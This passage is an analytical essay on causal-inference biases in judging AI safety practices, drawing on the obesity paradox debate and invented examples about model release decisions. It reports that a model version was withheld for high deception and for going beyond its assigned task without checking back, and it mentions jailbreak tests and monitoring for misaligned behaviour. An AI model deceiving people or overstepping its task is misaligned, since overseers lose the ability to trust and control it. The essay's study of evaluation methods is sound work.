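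Anthropic still matched safeguards to capability in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 could all significantly help someone with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it gave all three models filters against this. Opus 5.5 got broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research, because it was more capable in that area. A study of these models could compare broader safeguards with narrower ones, but it would have no model without safeguards for comparison.

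OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns the same reasoning into a rule. It requires safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its High threshold, meaning a capability that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI applied the rule for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025), and then to gpt-5-thinking. In cybersecurity, it rated GPT‑5.2‑Codex below High (*GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card*), and GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model it treated as High (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). If OpenAI follows its rule, it will never deploy a High model without safeguards, so a study would have no comparison group.

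OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT‑5.3‑Codex had crossed the threshold. It activated the safeguards as a precaution, and said it could not rule out that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had crossed it. Developers in this position act on suspicion, so a researcher who stratifies models by whether they actually crossed the threshold is using the wrong variable.

Even with confounding by indication, the guarded group can look safer than the unguarded one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the level above High. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools and monitored its reasoning for risky actions. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it strengthened the safeguards further. OpenAI reports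 that in tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for its less capable predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The more dangerous model therefore did better on this measure, though the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gain to one safeguard.

### Two-way causation and detection bias

Safeguards and danger can also affect each other in turn. A developer tests a model, strengthens its filter if the result is bad, and tests it again. A causal diagram cannot contain a loop, so it needs separate variables for each round: *first test result → filter strength → second test result → later filter strength*.

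Reverse causation can hide a strong effect completely. Suppose several models have attack success rates between 10% and 40% without a filter, and each developer strengthens the filter until the rate is 5%. The model that started at 10% needs a filter that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while the model that started at 40% needs one that stops seven-eighths of them. A researcher who compares the finished models finds the same 5% rate with weak and strong filters, and may conclude that filter strength makes no difference, even though removing the filters would return the rates to between 10% and 40%. The same pattern would appear if every developer just met a release standard, and the closer they all came to it, the less a researcher could learn about the filters by comparing finished models.

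Detection bias, by contrast, can arise even if danger has no influence on who adopts the safeguard. It occurs when developers or researchers look harder for harm in some models than in others, and so find more of the harm that is there. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* shows how much this can matter when doctors look for blood clots in patients with head injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients across four groups where they investigated only when they saw a clinical reason. They found clots in 15.1% of a group in which they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and in 20.7% of a group they scanned twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group, so differences between the patients may explain part of the increase. Similarly, *Beyond the operating room* cites a study in which better audits were associated with higher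 recorded rates of infection after surgery.

Suppose an unguarded model has 20 working jailbreaks and a safeguard would reduce them to 10. If outsiders find and report 20% of the jailbreaks in the unguarded model (four) but 60% of those in the guarded one (six), the number of reported jailbreaks will be 50% higher with the safeguard, even though it halves the actual number.

The ASL-3 safeguards themselves include extra searching for faults. Anthropic rewards anyone who reports a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the protections. It also monitors past conversations, as well as public forums and black markets where people share jailbreaks. These measures may well make the model safer, but they also lead people to find and record more of its faults. The number of known jailbreaks would therefore be a poor outcome measure for a study of ASL-3, even if Anthropic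 had assigned the protections at random.

Less capable models may also get less testing. Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, without the additional tests with human experts and participants. This was reasonable, since Anthropic had already tested more capable models. But a shorter list of worrying findings about Haiku 5.5 would not show that it is safer than a model that experts tested by hand.

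The best remedy is to give every model the same tests with the same effort. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all deployed uses in which the model works with tools, and this alone would probably have raised the raw count of alerts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT‑5.6 Sol did. This is better evidence of how the two models differ than deployment alert counts would be, although it cannot isolate the effect of any particular safeguard.

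### Choosing data and compute after seeing how good the algorithms are

The most detailed analysis of this kind of problem for AI models concerns capabilities. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates how quickly algorithms improve by tracking how loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell over the years in existing models for a given amount of computing power. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues against this estimate that developers probably decide how much data and computing power to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in smaller experiments.

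To isolate the problem, Whitfill leaves out model size and the part of the loss that no model can remove. The simplified equation is

$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)-\beta\varepsilon.$$

Here L is the loss, B is a constant, D is the amount of training data, and Y is the year, counted from a reference year Y₀. The coefficient β measures how much additional data helps, and ε is how much better a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β, which expresses the yearly improvement as an equivalent growth in data. Ho and colleagues had no measure of ε, so their regression omitted it.

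Let c be the covariance of ln D with ε, V the variance of ln D after removing its linear trend over time, and g the yearly growth of ln D along that trend. With enough data, the regression that omits ε gives

$$\hat\beta\to\beta\left(1+\frac{c}{V}\right),\qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}}\to\beta_{\text{year}}-\beta g\,\frac{c}{V}.$$

If developers with better algorithms use more data, c is positive. The regression then attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If these developers use less data, c is negative and the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to c, provided that datasets grow over time, that β and β_year are both positive, and that c is greater than −V. The last condition keeps the estimated β above zero.

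The theorem doesn't determine which way the bias goes, because the sign of c is uncertain. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both require good engineers. But a company with much better algorithms might beat its competitors with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence for a negative c. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Dividing by a β roughly nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

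Another reason to doubt the factor of nine is that it assumes only β is wrong, but the equations above imply that a negative c also inflates β_year. If this bias explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, progress would be overstated by more than a factor of nine. Ho and colleagues estimated progress at roughly 90% a year. If the bias did explain the whole gap, the true rate in the simplified model would be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. Training datasets grew far faster than that, so the bias can hardly be the whole explanation.

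Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data. The simulations set β to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, and varied the correlation between ε and ln D, with 1,000 runs for each value. At a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year. At −0.5, it estimated 93%. The error is larger at −0.5 because a negative correlation reduces the estimated β, which is the denominator of the rate. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much the quality of algorithms varies between developers, and the note warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. It recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or data in which something changed compute without changing the algorithms.

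Whitfill calls the problem selection bias, using the term in economists' broader sense, but algorithm quality is a confounder here, not a collider. The bias resembles confounding by indication because developers choose the treatment after seeing early signs of how well the model is likely to perform.

The same reasoning applies when developers choose how much safety training to give a model. Suppose each week of safety training lowers the attack success rate by two percentage points, and developers add one week for every five percentage points in a model's initial rate. A model that starts at 10% gets two weeks of training and ends at 6%, while a model that starts at 30% gets six weeks and ends at 18%. Among the finished models, each additional week of training is associated with an attack success rate three points higher.

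## The obesity paradox and what its debate established

Epidemiologists have blamed both collider bias and reverse causation for the obesity paradox. Obesity raises mortality in the general population, but among people with heart disease, diabetes or certain other chronic illnesses, heavier patients often live longer. If the extra weight really protects these patients, doctors may be wrong to tell them to lose it.

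Most studies measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 18.5 to 24.9 counts as normal, 25 to 29.9 as overweight, and 30 or more as obese. Banack and Kaufman (2014), in *The obesity paradox*, compared the mortality of 17,636 American adults who took part in a national health survey between 1988 and 1994. Obese people were 24% more likely than the other participants to die by the end of 2006 (risk ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.39). The ratio was 1.30 among participants without cardiovascular disease but 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) among those with it. These figures adjust for age, sex, race, education and smoking status.

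### Collider bias from studying only the ill

The diagram for this explanation is *obesity → heart disease ← hidden cause → death*. Heart patients who aren't obese must have become ill from another cause, such as a genetic variant, and that cause may be deadlier than obesity.

Banack and Kaufman simulated 10,000 people to show how this could happen. A fifth of them are obese, and a tenth have a hidden factor that always causes both heart disease and death. Among people without the factor, obesity raises the chance of heart disease from 10% to 40% and the chance of death from 10% to 20%. On average, the heart patients in such a simulation look like this:

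| Heart patients | With the hidden factor | Without it | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese | 800 | 720 | 872 | 57% |
| Obese | 200 | 720 | 344 | 37% |

Obesity never helps anyone in this simulation, yet the obese patients die much less often because only about a fifth of them have the lethal factor, compared with more than half of the other patients.

In a second simulation there is no hidden factor, and obesity does protect heart patients. It halves their chance of death from 20% to 10%, but doubles everybody else's from 5% to 10%. The results are similar to those of the first simulation. The odds ratio between obesity and death in the whole population is 1.76 in the first simulation and 1.77 in the second, and among heart patients it is 0.51 and 0.69. A researcher who had only the data on obesity, heart disease and death could not tell which simulation produced them.

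This also limits what one can learn from Banack and Kaufman's correction for selection bias. They divide the observed risk ratio by a selection factor, calculated from four selection probabilities like the multiplier that changed the odds ratio in the hospital example. A factor of 0.6 turns 0.79 into 1.32, so obesity looks harmful again. They argue that the real bias could easily be this large, since far fewer than 60% of the participants had cardiovascular disease. But as the hospital example showed, a small share does not create bias by itself. The correction also makes obesity look harmful in the second simulation, where obesity protects patients. Banack and Kaufman acknowledge that their analysis doesn't exclude other explanations.

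Lajous, Bijon and colleagues (2014), in *Body mass index, diabetes, and mortality in French women*, found the paradox in a single population. They followed 88,373 women who did not have diabetes in 1990 for an average of 16.7 years, during which 2,421 developed diabetes and 3,750 died. Among women without diabetes, those who were overweight or obese died at 1.42 times the rate of women of normal weight (interval 1.32 to 1.53). Among women who developed diabetes, the ratio was 0.69, but the interval ran from 0.40 to 1.18, so the data do not establish that extra weight protected them. The data do suggest that the ratio differed between the two groups, since a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Lajous and colleagues propose selection bias as a simple explanation.

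### Smoking

Smokers tend to be thinner than nonsmokers and die younger, so smoking is an ordinary confounder (*BMI ← smoking → death*) even in a study of the whole population. Samuel Preston and Andrew Stokes argued in 2014 that restricting a study to people who are ill makes this confounding worse, because smoking also causes some of those illnesses.

In an invented example, 40% of thin people and 30% of obese people smoke. Diabetes affects 5% of thin non-smokers and 20% of obese non-smokers, and smoking adds five percentage points to the rate in both groups. Among diabetics, 57% of thin people and 35% of obese people smoke, a gap of 22 points, compared with 10 points in the whole population. *From bad to worse* examines the same amplification with data from a cohort of 15,792 American adults.

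Preston and Stokes found evidence of collider bias among Americans with diabetes or prediabetes. Heavier people had lower mortality than people of normal weight if they had ever smoked, but not if they had never smoked. A biological benefit of body fat would have to depend on smoking to produce this pattern.

Adjusting for smoking should close this path, and in general populations it makes little difference. Banack and Kaufman cite an analysis in which it moved the BMI with the lowest mortality only from 25.0 to 24.3. But this result doesn't show how much smoking matters among the ill, where the gap between thin and heavy people is wider. They adjusted their own ratio of 0.79 for smoking status, but people with the same status can have smoked very different amounts.

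### Illness-related weight loss and weight histories

Severe illness can cause both weight loss and death (*low BMI ← severe illness → death*). Epidemiologists usually call this reverse causation, although when the outcome is death, the illness is a confounder. Restricting the study to patients worsens this bias too, because illness severe enough to cause weight loss is more common among them.

The usual remedy is to exclude people who were already ill or who died soon after the study began. Banack and Kaufman report that this made little difference in several studies, and that in one of them, excluding the first four years of deaths changed the estimate by less than 1%. But some illnesses cause weight loss for more than four years, and a study of heart patients cannot exclude everyone who is ill.

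Weight histories address the problem more directly, by separating people who were always thin from people who became thin. Suppose a study has 100 heart patients of normal weight and 100 who are obese. Sixty of the normal-weight patients have always had a normal weight, and 10% of them die. The other forty used to be obese, and 30% of them die. The normal-weight group therefore has a death rate of 18%. If 15% of the obese patients die, obesity looks protective, even though the patients who were never obese have the lowest death rate. Classifying everyone by the highest weight they have ever had gives a death rate of about 19% for people who were ever obese and 10% for the rest.

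Stokes and Preston used weight histories in a 2015 study of Americans with cardiovascular disease and concluded that smoking and reverse causation create the paradox in this population. But people may misremember their past weight, and the method groups those who lost weight on purpose with those who lost it through illness.

A researcher can also use a weight recorded before the diagnosis. Deirdre Tobias and colleagues did this with 11,427 American nurses and other health professionals who developed type 2 diabetes, excluding anyone who already had cardiovascular disease or cancer. MDedge's *'Obesity paradox' refuted* reports that mortality followed a J-shaped curve and that excess weight gave no survival benefit. Everyone in this study had diabetes, so it conditioned on the same collider as the studies that found a paradox. If conditioning on diabetes alone were enough to reverse the association,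 the reversal should probably have appeared here too, unless the adjustments happened to account for the hidden cause.

### Body mass index as a poor measure

BMI doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, or fat around the organs from fat under the skin. This could matter more among the ill than in the general population, because a patient's low BMI may reflect muscle loss. The causal diagram is then *body fat → BMI ← muscle → survival*, and patients with a high BMI may survive longer because of their muscle.

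The evidence on other measures is mixed. Banack and Kaufman note that waist circumference correlates with BMI at 0.85 to 0.94 in adults, so replacing one with the other should change little. They also note that one research group found the paradox in heart patients whichever measure it used. But among people with type 2 diabetes, *Body mass index versus surrogate measures of central adiposity* found the paradox with BMI and waist circumference but not with waist-to-height ratio. Even with BMI, only overweight patients had an advantage, and patients with mild obesity did no better than those of normal weight.

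*Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox*, a review that defends the paradox, argues that critics who accept BMI as evidence that obesity causes disease can't reject it when it shows a benefit. This argument assumes that BMI measures fat equally well in everyone. If wasting is much more common among patients, BMI can be adequate in the general population but misleading in a heart clinic.

### A real protective effect

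Fat might help sick people survive. Heart failure can make patients lose muscle, bone and fat, and obese patients have larger reserves. Fat tissue also releases hormones that may reduce inflammation. Banack and Kaufman consider these mechanisms plausible but say they need more evidence from animal models and clinical studies.

One argument for a real effect is that some of the supposed benefit also appears in general populations. *Body mass index versus surrogate measures of central adiposity* cites a meta-analysis of 97 general-population studies in which overweight people, though not obese people, survived longer than people of normal weight. Restricting a study to patients cannot have caused this result, but smoking and illness-related weight loss still could have.

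More recent cohort studies have not settled the debate. In 2023, *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality in patients* found an obesity paradox in its adjusted analyses and among patients with particular illnesses, and attributed it at least partly to collider bias. Diabetes, high blood pressure and earlier heart attacks become more common as BMI rises, but they also have other causes. Adjusting for them in a regression can therefore create the same bias as studying only patients who have them. It can also remove some of obesity's real harm from the estimate, since obesity may kill largely by causing these illnesses.

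### Genetic instruments and surviving to eighty

Mendelian randomisation can also avoid reverse causation, by using genetic variants that affect BMI in place of BMI itself. A person has these variants from conception, so an illness in old age can't change them. If the variants affect mortality only through BMI and share no common cause with mortality, an association between the two is evidence that BMI affects mortality.

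In *Body mass index, waist circumference, and mortality in subjects older than 80* (2024), Lv, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 5,306 people in China with a mean age of 90.6. They built one genetic score from 58 variants associated with BMI and another from 49 variants associated with waist circumference. A genetic tendency towards a higher BMI was associated with lower mortality, while a genetic tendency towards a larger waist was associated with higher mortality. This seems to support a benefit of body mass in extreme old age, though not of fat around the waist.

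But people had to live past eighty to enter the study. If a high BMI kills some people earlier, survival is a collider on the path *variants → BMI → survival to 80 ← frailty → death after 80*. Suppose half of all people are frail from the start, and BMI has no effect on mortality after eighty. Among people with a low genetic score for BMI, 70% of the robust and 35% of the frail reach eighty, compared with 60% and 15% among people with a high score. A third of the low-score survivors are then frail, but only a fifth of the high-score survivors are. If 30% of robust survivors and 60% of frail survivors die during the study, mortality will be 40% with a low score and 36% with a high one. A high BMI will appear to protect people over eighty because, before that age, it killed a larger share of the frail than of the robust.

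As with the people who stayed at home in the hospital example, the bias would disappear if a high score cut everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion. Illness would also confound the genetic comparison if some variants affect BMI in old age by causing disease or frailty.

### The dispute over the size of the bias

Maria Glymour and Eric Vittinghoff objected in the title of a 2014 commentary that "just because it's possible doesn't mean it's plausible". They showed that collider bias must be very strong to reverse a real effect. *Does selection bias explain the obesity paradox among individuals with cardiovascular disease?* used sensitivity analysis to argue that this bias could explain the paradox.

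In 2016, Matthew Sperrin and colleagues calculated the bias over a wide range of assumptions. Let A be obesity, M diabetes, U a hidden cause and Y death, each either 0 or 1. Their model is

$$\text{logit}\,P(M{=}1)=\alpha_0+\alpha_AA+\alpha_UU+\alpha_{AU}AU,$$

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1)=\beta_0+\beta_AA+\beta_UU+\beta_MM,$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 multiplies them by 20. Half of the population is obese, half has the hidden cause, and the constants keep diabetes and death near 50%. The researchers varied the strength of the paths through the hidden cause from −3 to 3 and set the effect of obesity on death, β_A, to either 0 or 1. They also set β_M to zero, believing that this made no difference.

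They found only small biases in most cases. When obesity raised the odds of death 2.7-fold, the association reversed only if all three links through the hidden cause had odds ratios of about 20, and then only slightly. They concluded that collider bias could be part of the explanation but was unlikely to be the main one, because researchers would hardly overlook such a strong cause of both diabetes and death.

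Viallon and Dufournet (2016), in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?*, replied that this calculation contained a mistake. Sperrin and colleagues wanted the effect of obesity among people who actually have diabetes,

$$E[Y(1)\mid M{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid M{=}1].$$

Their formula assumed that these people would still have diabetes if they had not been obese. But obesity causes diabetes, so some of them would not.

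The difference can be large even without a hidden cause. Suppose half of a population is obese, and obesity raises the risk of diabetes from 10% to 30%. Diabetes raises the risk of death from 10% to 30%, and obesity has no other effect on death. Among diabetics, 30% die whether or not they are obese, so a study of diabetics would find no association between obesity and death. But if obesity never prevents diabetes, two-thirds of the obese diabetics would not have developed it if they had not been obese, and the risk of death for obese diabetics as a whole would have been 16.7% instead of 30%. Obesity therefore raised the risk by 13.3 points among obese diabetics, and by 10 points on average across all diabetics.

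This is a good objection to the formula, but the study misses the 10 points because it conditions on a mediator. They aren't collider bias, since nothing in the example connects obesity to death through a collider. Viallon and Dufournet therefore also considered the controlled direct effect, which is the effect obesity would have on death if everybody had diabetes. For this effect, they concede that the original argument is mostly valid as long as the causes of death do not interact. With interactions, Viallon and Dufournet could produce a clear reversal.

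The table compares two settings from Sperrin and colleagues with one from Viallon and Dufournet. The last four rows follow from the coefficients above them.

| | Sperrin and colleagues, moderate links | Sperrin and colleagues, strong links | Viallon and Dufournet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity → diabetes (α_A) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden cause → diabetes (α_U) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Their interaction (α_AU) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
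| Obesity → death (β_A) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden cause → death (β_U) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Diabetes → death (β_M) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obesity × diabetes | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Hidden cause × diabetes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Obesity × hidden cause, and the three-way term | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| Deaths among obese diabetics | 52.3% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| Deaths among other diabetics | 53.7% | 67.8% | 78.1% |
| Odds ratio a study would find | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
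| Odds ratio of the controlled direct effect | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.12 |

In the last column, obesity slightly raises the risk of death but appears to lower it substantially, so collider bias can produce the whole paradox. But this scenario is hard to accept as realistic, although Viallon and Dufournet describe it that way. Because of the interactions, the hidden cause multiplies the odds of death by about 150 among diabetics who aren't obese and by about 1,100 among obese ones. It raises the share of diabetics who die from 9% to more than 90%. A cause that strong comes close to Banack and Kaufman's lethal factor, and it is the kind that Sperrin and colleagues thought nobody would overlook.

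A milder hidden factor would not have reversed the association in Banack and Kaufman's simulation either. If it raised everyone's chances of heart disease and death by only 20 percentage points each, 23% of obese heart patients and 15% of other heart patients would die. The bias would shrink the apparent harm of obesity from 10 points to 8.

### Which effect of obesity matters

Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2017), in *Response to 'Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?'*, also turned to the controlled direct effect. Vansteelandt (2017), in *Asking too much of epidemiologic studies*, credits them with recognising the difficulties in their original calculation, but argues that both sides were asking the wrong question. The controlled direct effect describes how obesity would affect people if they were all given diabetes, an intervention that no doctor is considering.

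The effect among people who actually have diabetes is closer to what doctors want to know, but calculating it requires knowing who would have become diabetic at a different weight. The example above required the assumption that obesity never prevents diabetes. Even an experiment could not fully test this, because each person has only one weight at a time.

Vansteelandt also thinks that the models probably understate the bias, because they include only one hidden cause with two possible values, and obesity doesn't affect it. If obesity, diabetes and the hidden cause are instead normally distributed measurements, conditioning on diabetes creates a standardised association between obesity and the hidden cause of

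$$\frac{-\rho_{MU}\,\rho_{MA}}{1-\rho_{MA}^2},$$

where ρ_MU is the correlation of diabetes with the hidden cause and ρ_MA its correlation with obesity. If M were a confounder with the same correlations, failing to adjust for it would create an association of ρ_MU ρ_MA. With both correlations at 0.3, collider bias gives −0.10 and confounding gives 0.09. If the correlation with obesity rises to 0.8, they become −0.67 and 0.24. Collider bias can thus be much larger than confounding, although only part of it reaches the association between obesity and death.

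Doctors can only treat patients who are already ill, so Vansteelandt recommends studying how changes in weight after diagnosis affect survival. Researchers should also specify how people would lose the weight, because diet and exercise may have different effects. Illness can still cause weight loss after diagnosis, so this approach does not remove reverse causation. Viallon and Dufournet consider a randomised trial of a specific intervention the safer approach.

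### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Hailey Banack, who made the case for collider bias in 2014, later moved the emphasis to its size. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, write that the magnitude of the bias matters more in practice than whether the diagram contains it. They describe a limit on how far the bias can move a risk ratio. Let r₁ and r₀ be the risk ratios between the hidden cause and death among obese and non-obese people, and let s₁ and s₀ be those between the hidden cause and the disease. The bias can change the risk ratio between obesity and death by a factor of at most

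$$\frac{r_1s_1}{r_1+s_1-1}\times\frac{r_0s_0}{r_0+s_0-1}.$$

If all four ratios are 2, the limit is 1.8. If any pair contains a 1, that pair contributes nothing.

For the American survey, the formula gives a minimum strength for the hidden cause. Bias would have to change the risk ratio by a factor of 1.57 to turn a true 1.24 into 0.79, so if the four ratios are equal, each must be at least about 1.8. Even if obesity had no effect on heart patients, each would have to be at least 1.5. Smoking may well be that strong, but the survey's figures already adjust for smoking status, so the hidden cause would have to be something else or some part of smoking that the adjustment missed. Because the formula gives the largest possible bias, a cause that barely reaches the minimum will usually produce too little bias to explain the result.

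A causal diagram with a collider shows only that collider bias is possible. To attribute a particular result to this bias, a researcher has to name a hidden cause and show that its effects are large enough to explain the result. For example, if a safety practice looks harmful among released AI models, the researcher would need to estimate how strongly latent hazard affects both a model's chance of release and its later behaviour.

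## Selection on deployment: what release decisions do to the evidence

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its Astra model, in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company saw high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back for directions. These problems appeared in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

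A study of deployed models will never include GPT-6.1 Astra, because it behaved badly enough for OpenAI to withhold it. The study can include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these two models scored similarly on most measures of alignment in OpenAI's own tests. A researcher who followed only the released versions would therefore see fairly steady behaviour and miss the worse behaviour of the version in between.

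OpenAI may have made other decisions like this one. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it takes models from research to employee use and then public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had delayed several models that did not yet satisfy its safety standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them. OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of safety and accepts that this slows its releases.

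### Two causes of release

OpenAI reviews both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. Release therefore has at least two causes, and the causal diagram contains the path *safety practice → release ← latent hazard → harm*. The practice also affects harm directly (*safety practice → harm*), which is the effect researchers usually want to estimate. Release is a collider on the longer path, so a study that includes only released models conditions on release and opens that path.

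The practice makes release more likely and latent hazard makes it less likely, so among released models, those that had the practice will tend to be more hazardous than those that didn't. A hazardous model needs something in its favour to pass a safety review, and that may be a good safeguard.

Two reviews in a row can strengthen this association. A model's chance of passing both is its chance of passing the first times its chance of then passing the second, so the reviews' effects on the odds ratio also multiply. If each review doubles the odds ratio between the practice and latent hazard, the two together quadruple it.

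### An invented example with 400 models

In an invented example, developers train 400 models, half with low latent hazard and half with high. They use the practice on exactly half of each group, so nothing confounds the comparison at this stage. Without the practice, 2% of the low-hazard models and 10% of the high-hazard models would cause serious harm if deployed. The practice cuts both rates by a fifth. Developers then decide which models to release.

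| Models | Trained | Released | Chance of harm | Expected harmful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the practice, low hazard | 100 | 90 | 1.6% | 1.44 |
| With the practice, high hazard | 100 | 60 | 8% | 4.80 |
| Without it, low hazard | 100 | 60 | 2% | 1.20 |
| Without it, high hazard | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |

Among the released models, 4.16% of those with the practice cause harm (6.24 of 150), compared with 3.14% of those without it (2.20 of 70). A study of released models would therefore show a harm rate about a third higher with the practice, even though the practice makes every model safer.

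This happens because high-hazard models make up 40% of the released models with the practice and 14% of those without it. The practice and latent hazard were unrelated among all 400 models, but among the released ones the odds ratio between them is (0.6 × 0.6)/(0.9 × 0.1) = 4.

The data on released models cannot prove that release decisions created the association between the practice and hazard. Of the 150 low-hazard models that were released, 60% had the practice, compared with 86% of the 70 high-hazard models. Developers could have produced the same data by releasing every model they trained but using the practice more often on hazardous ones, which would be confounding by indication. In both cases, comparing models with the same latent hazard would give the right answer, but latent hazard is by definition unmeasured.

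The result depends heavily on how developers treat hazardous models without the practice. The next table changes only their release rate.

| Release rate of high-hazard models without the practice | Harm with the practice | Harm without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.16% | 2.00% | 2.08 |
| 10% | 4.16% | 3.14% | 1.32 |
| 30% | 4.16% | 4.67% | 0.89 |
| 40% | 4.16% | 5.20% | 0.80 |

At a release rate of about 22%, the two groups cause harm equally often, so the practice seems to do nothing. At 30% it looks helpful, but only about half as helpful as it really is. At 40% the bias disappears, because the practice multiplies a model's chance of release by 1.5 whether the hazard is low or high. The release probability therefore factorises, and the two causes stay independent. At this rate developers still release hazardous models less often than safe ones and prefer models with the practice.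 Bias arises in this example only when developers are *especially* reluctant to release a hazardous model that lacks the practice.

Developers have good reason to be especially reluctant. OpenAI's rule for dangerous capabilities requires this, and a developer that applied such a rule to latent hazard would match the table's first row, where a useful practice appears to double the harm. Astra is close to a real example, because its hacking ability led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had measured that ability, and researchers can adjust for a measured hazard if the developer publishes the result.

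Release decisions can also make a practice look better than it is. Suppose the developers who use the practice are careful in general and release 80% of their low-hazard models but only 20% of their high-hazard ones, while other developers release 90% of both kinds. Among released models, the harm rate is 2.88% with the practice and 6% without it. A practice that reduces harm by a fifth appears to cut it by more than half because the careful developers also withheld most of their high-hazard models. In the diagram, the open path is *safety practice ← careful developer → release ← latent hazard → harm*.

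A study that pools many developers may contain both patterns, one within each company and the other between companies. A researcher would need to know how each developer makes release decisions to work out the direction of the bias. Jackson objects that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. This objection is about accountability, but secrecy about these decisions would also deprive researchers of the information they need to correct their comparisons.

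### Four questions about the same models

The comparison of 4.16% with 3.14% is the right answer to one question but not to others. Let R(1) = 1 if developers would release a model with the practice, and R(0) = 1 if they would release it without the practice. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be 1 if the model would cause serious harm once deployed, with and without the practice, and 0 otherwise. At least four estimands are of interest.

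| Question | With the practice | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm if developers deployed every model? | 4.80% | 6.00% | 0.80 |
| How much harm among the models they release? | 4.16% | 3.14% | 1.32 |
| How much harm per model trained? | 3.12% | 1.10% | 2.84 |
| How much harm among models they would release either way? | 2.51% | 3.14% | 0.80 |

If developers deployed every model, the expected harm would be E[Y(1)] with the practice and E[Y(0)] without it. Comparing the two comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether a practice makes models safer. The comparison resembles the controlled direct effect in the obesity debate, which is calculated as if everybody had been given diabetes. An engineer who has to release a particular model and is deciding whether to add the practice needs to know that it would cut the risk by a fifth, even though nobody wants to deploy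 every model, just as nobody wants to give everybody diabetes.

Among released models, the difference in harm between those with the practice and those without it is E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1], or 1.02 percentage points. Mathur and Shpitser call this the net treatment difference. The naive comparison estimates it correctly in this example because developers used the practice without regard to hazard. A customer who knows only which released models had the practice would be safer choosing one without it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a developer should remove the practice from a model that has it.

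The harm per model trained is E[R(a)Y(a)], where a is 1 with the practice and 0 without it, and an unreleased model counts as causing no harm. The practice almost triples it. This is a real causal effect, because for every 200 models trained, the practice raises the number released from 70 to 150, and many of the additional ones are hazardous. A government deciding whether to subsidise a safeguard might care about harm per model trained more than any other measure, because it includes what developers do once the safeguard makes them feel able to release more.

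Even without collider bias, harm per model trained can still be higher with the practice than without it. If developers release 40% of hazardous models without the practice, the ratio among released models is correct at 0.80, but the harm per model trained is 3.12% with the practice and 2.60% without it.

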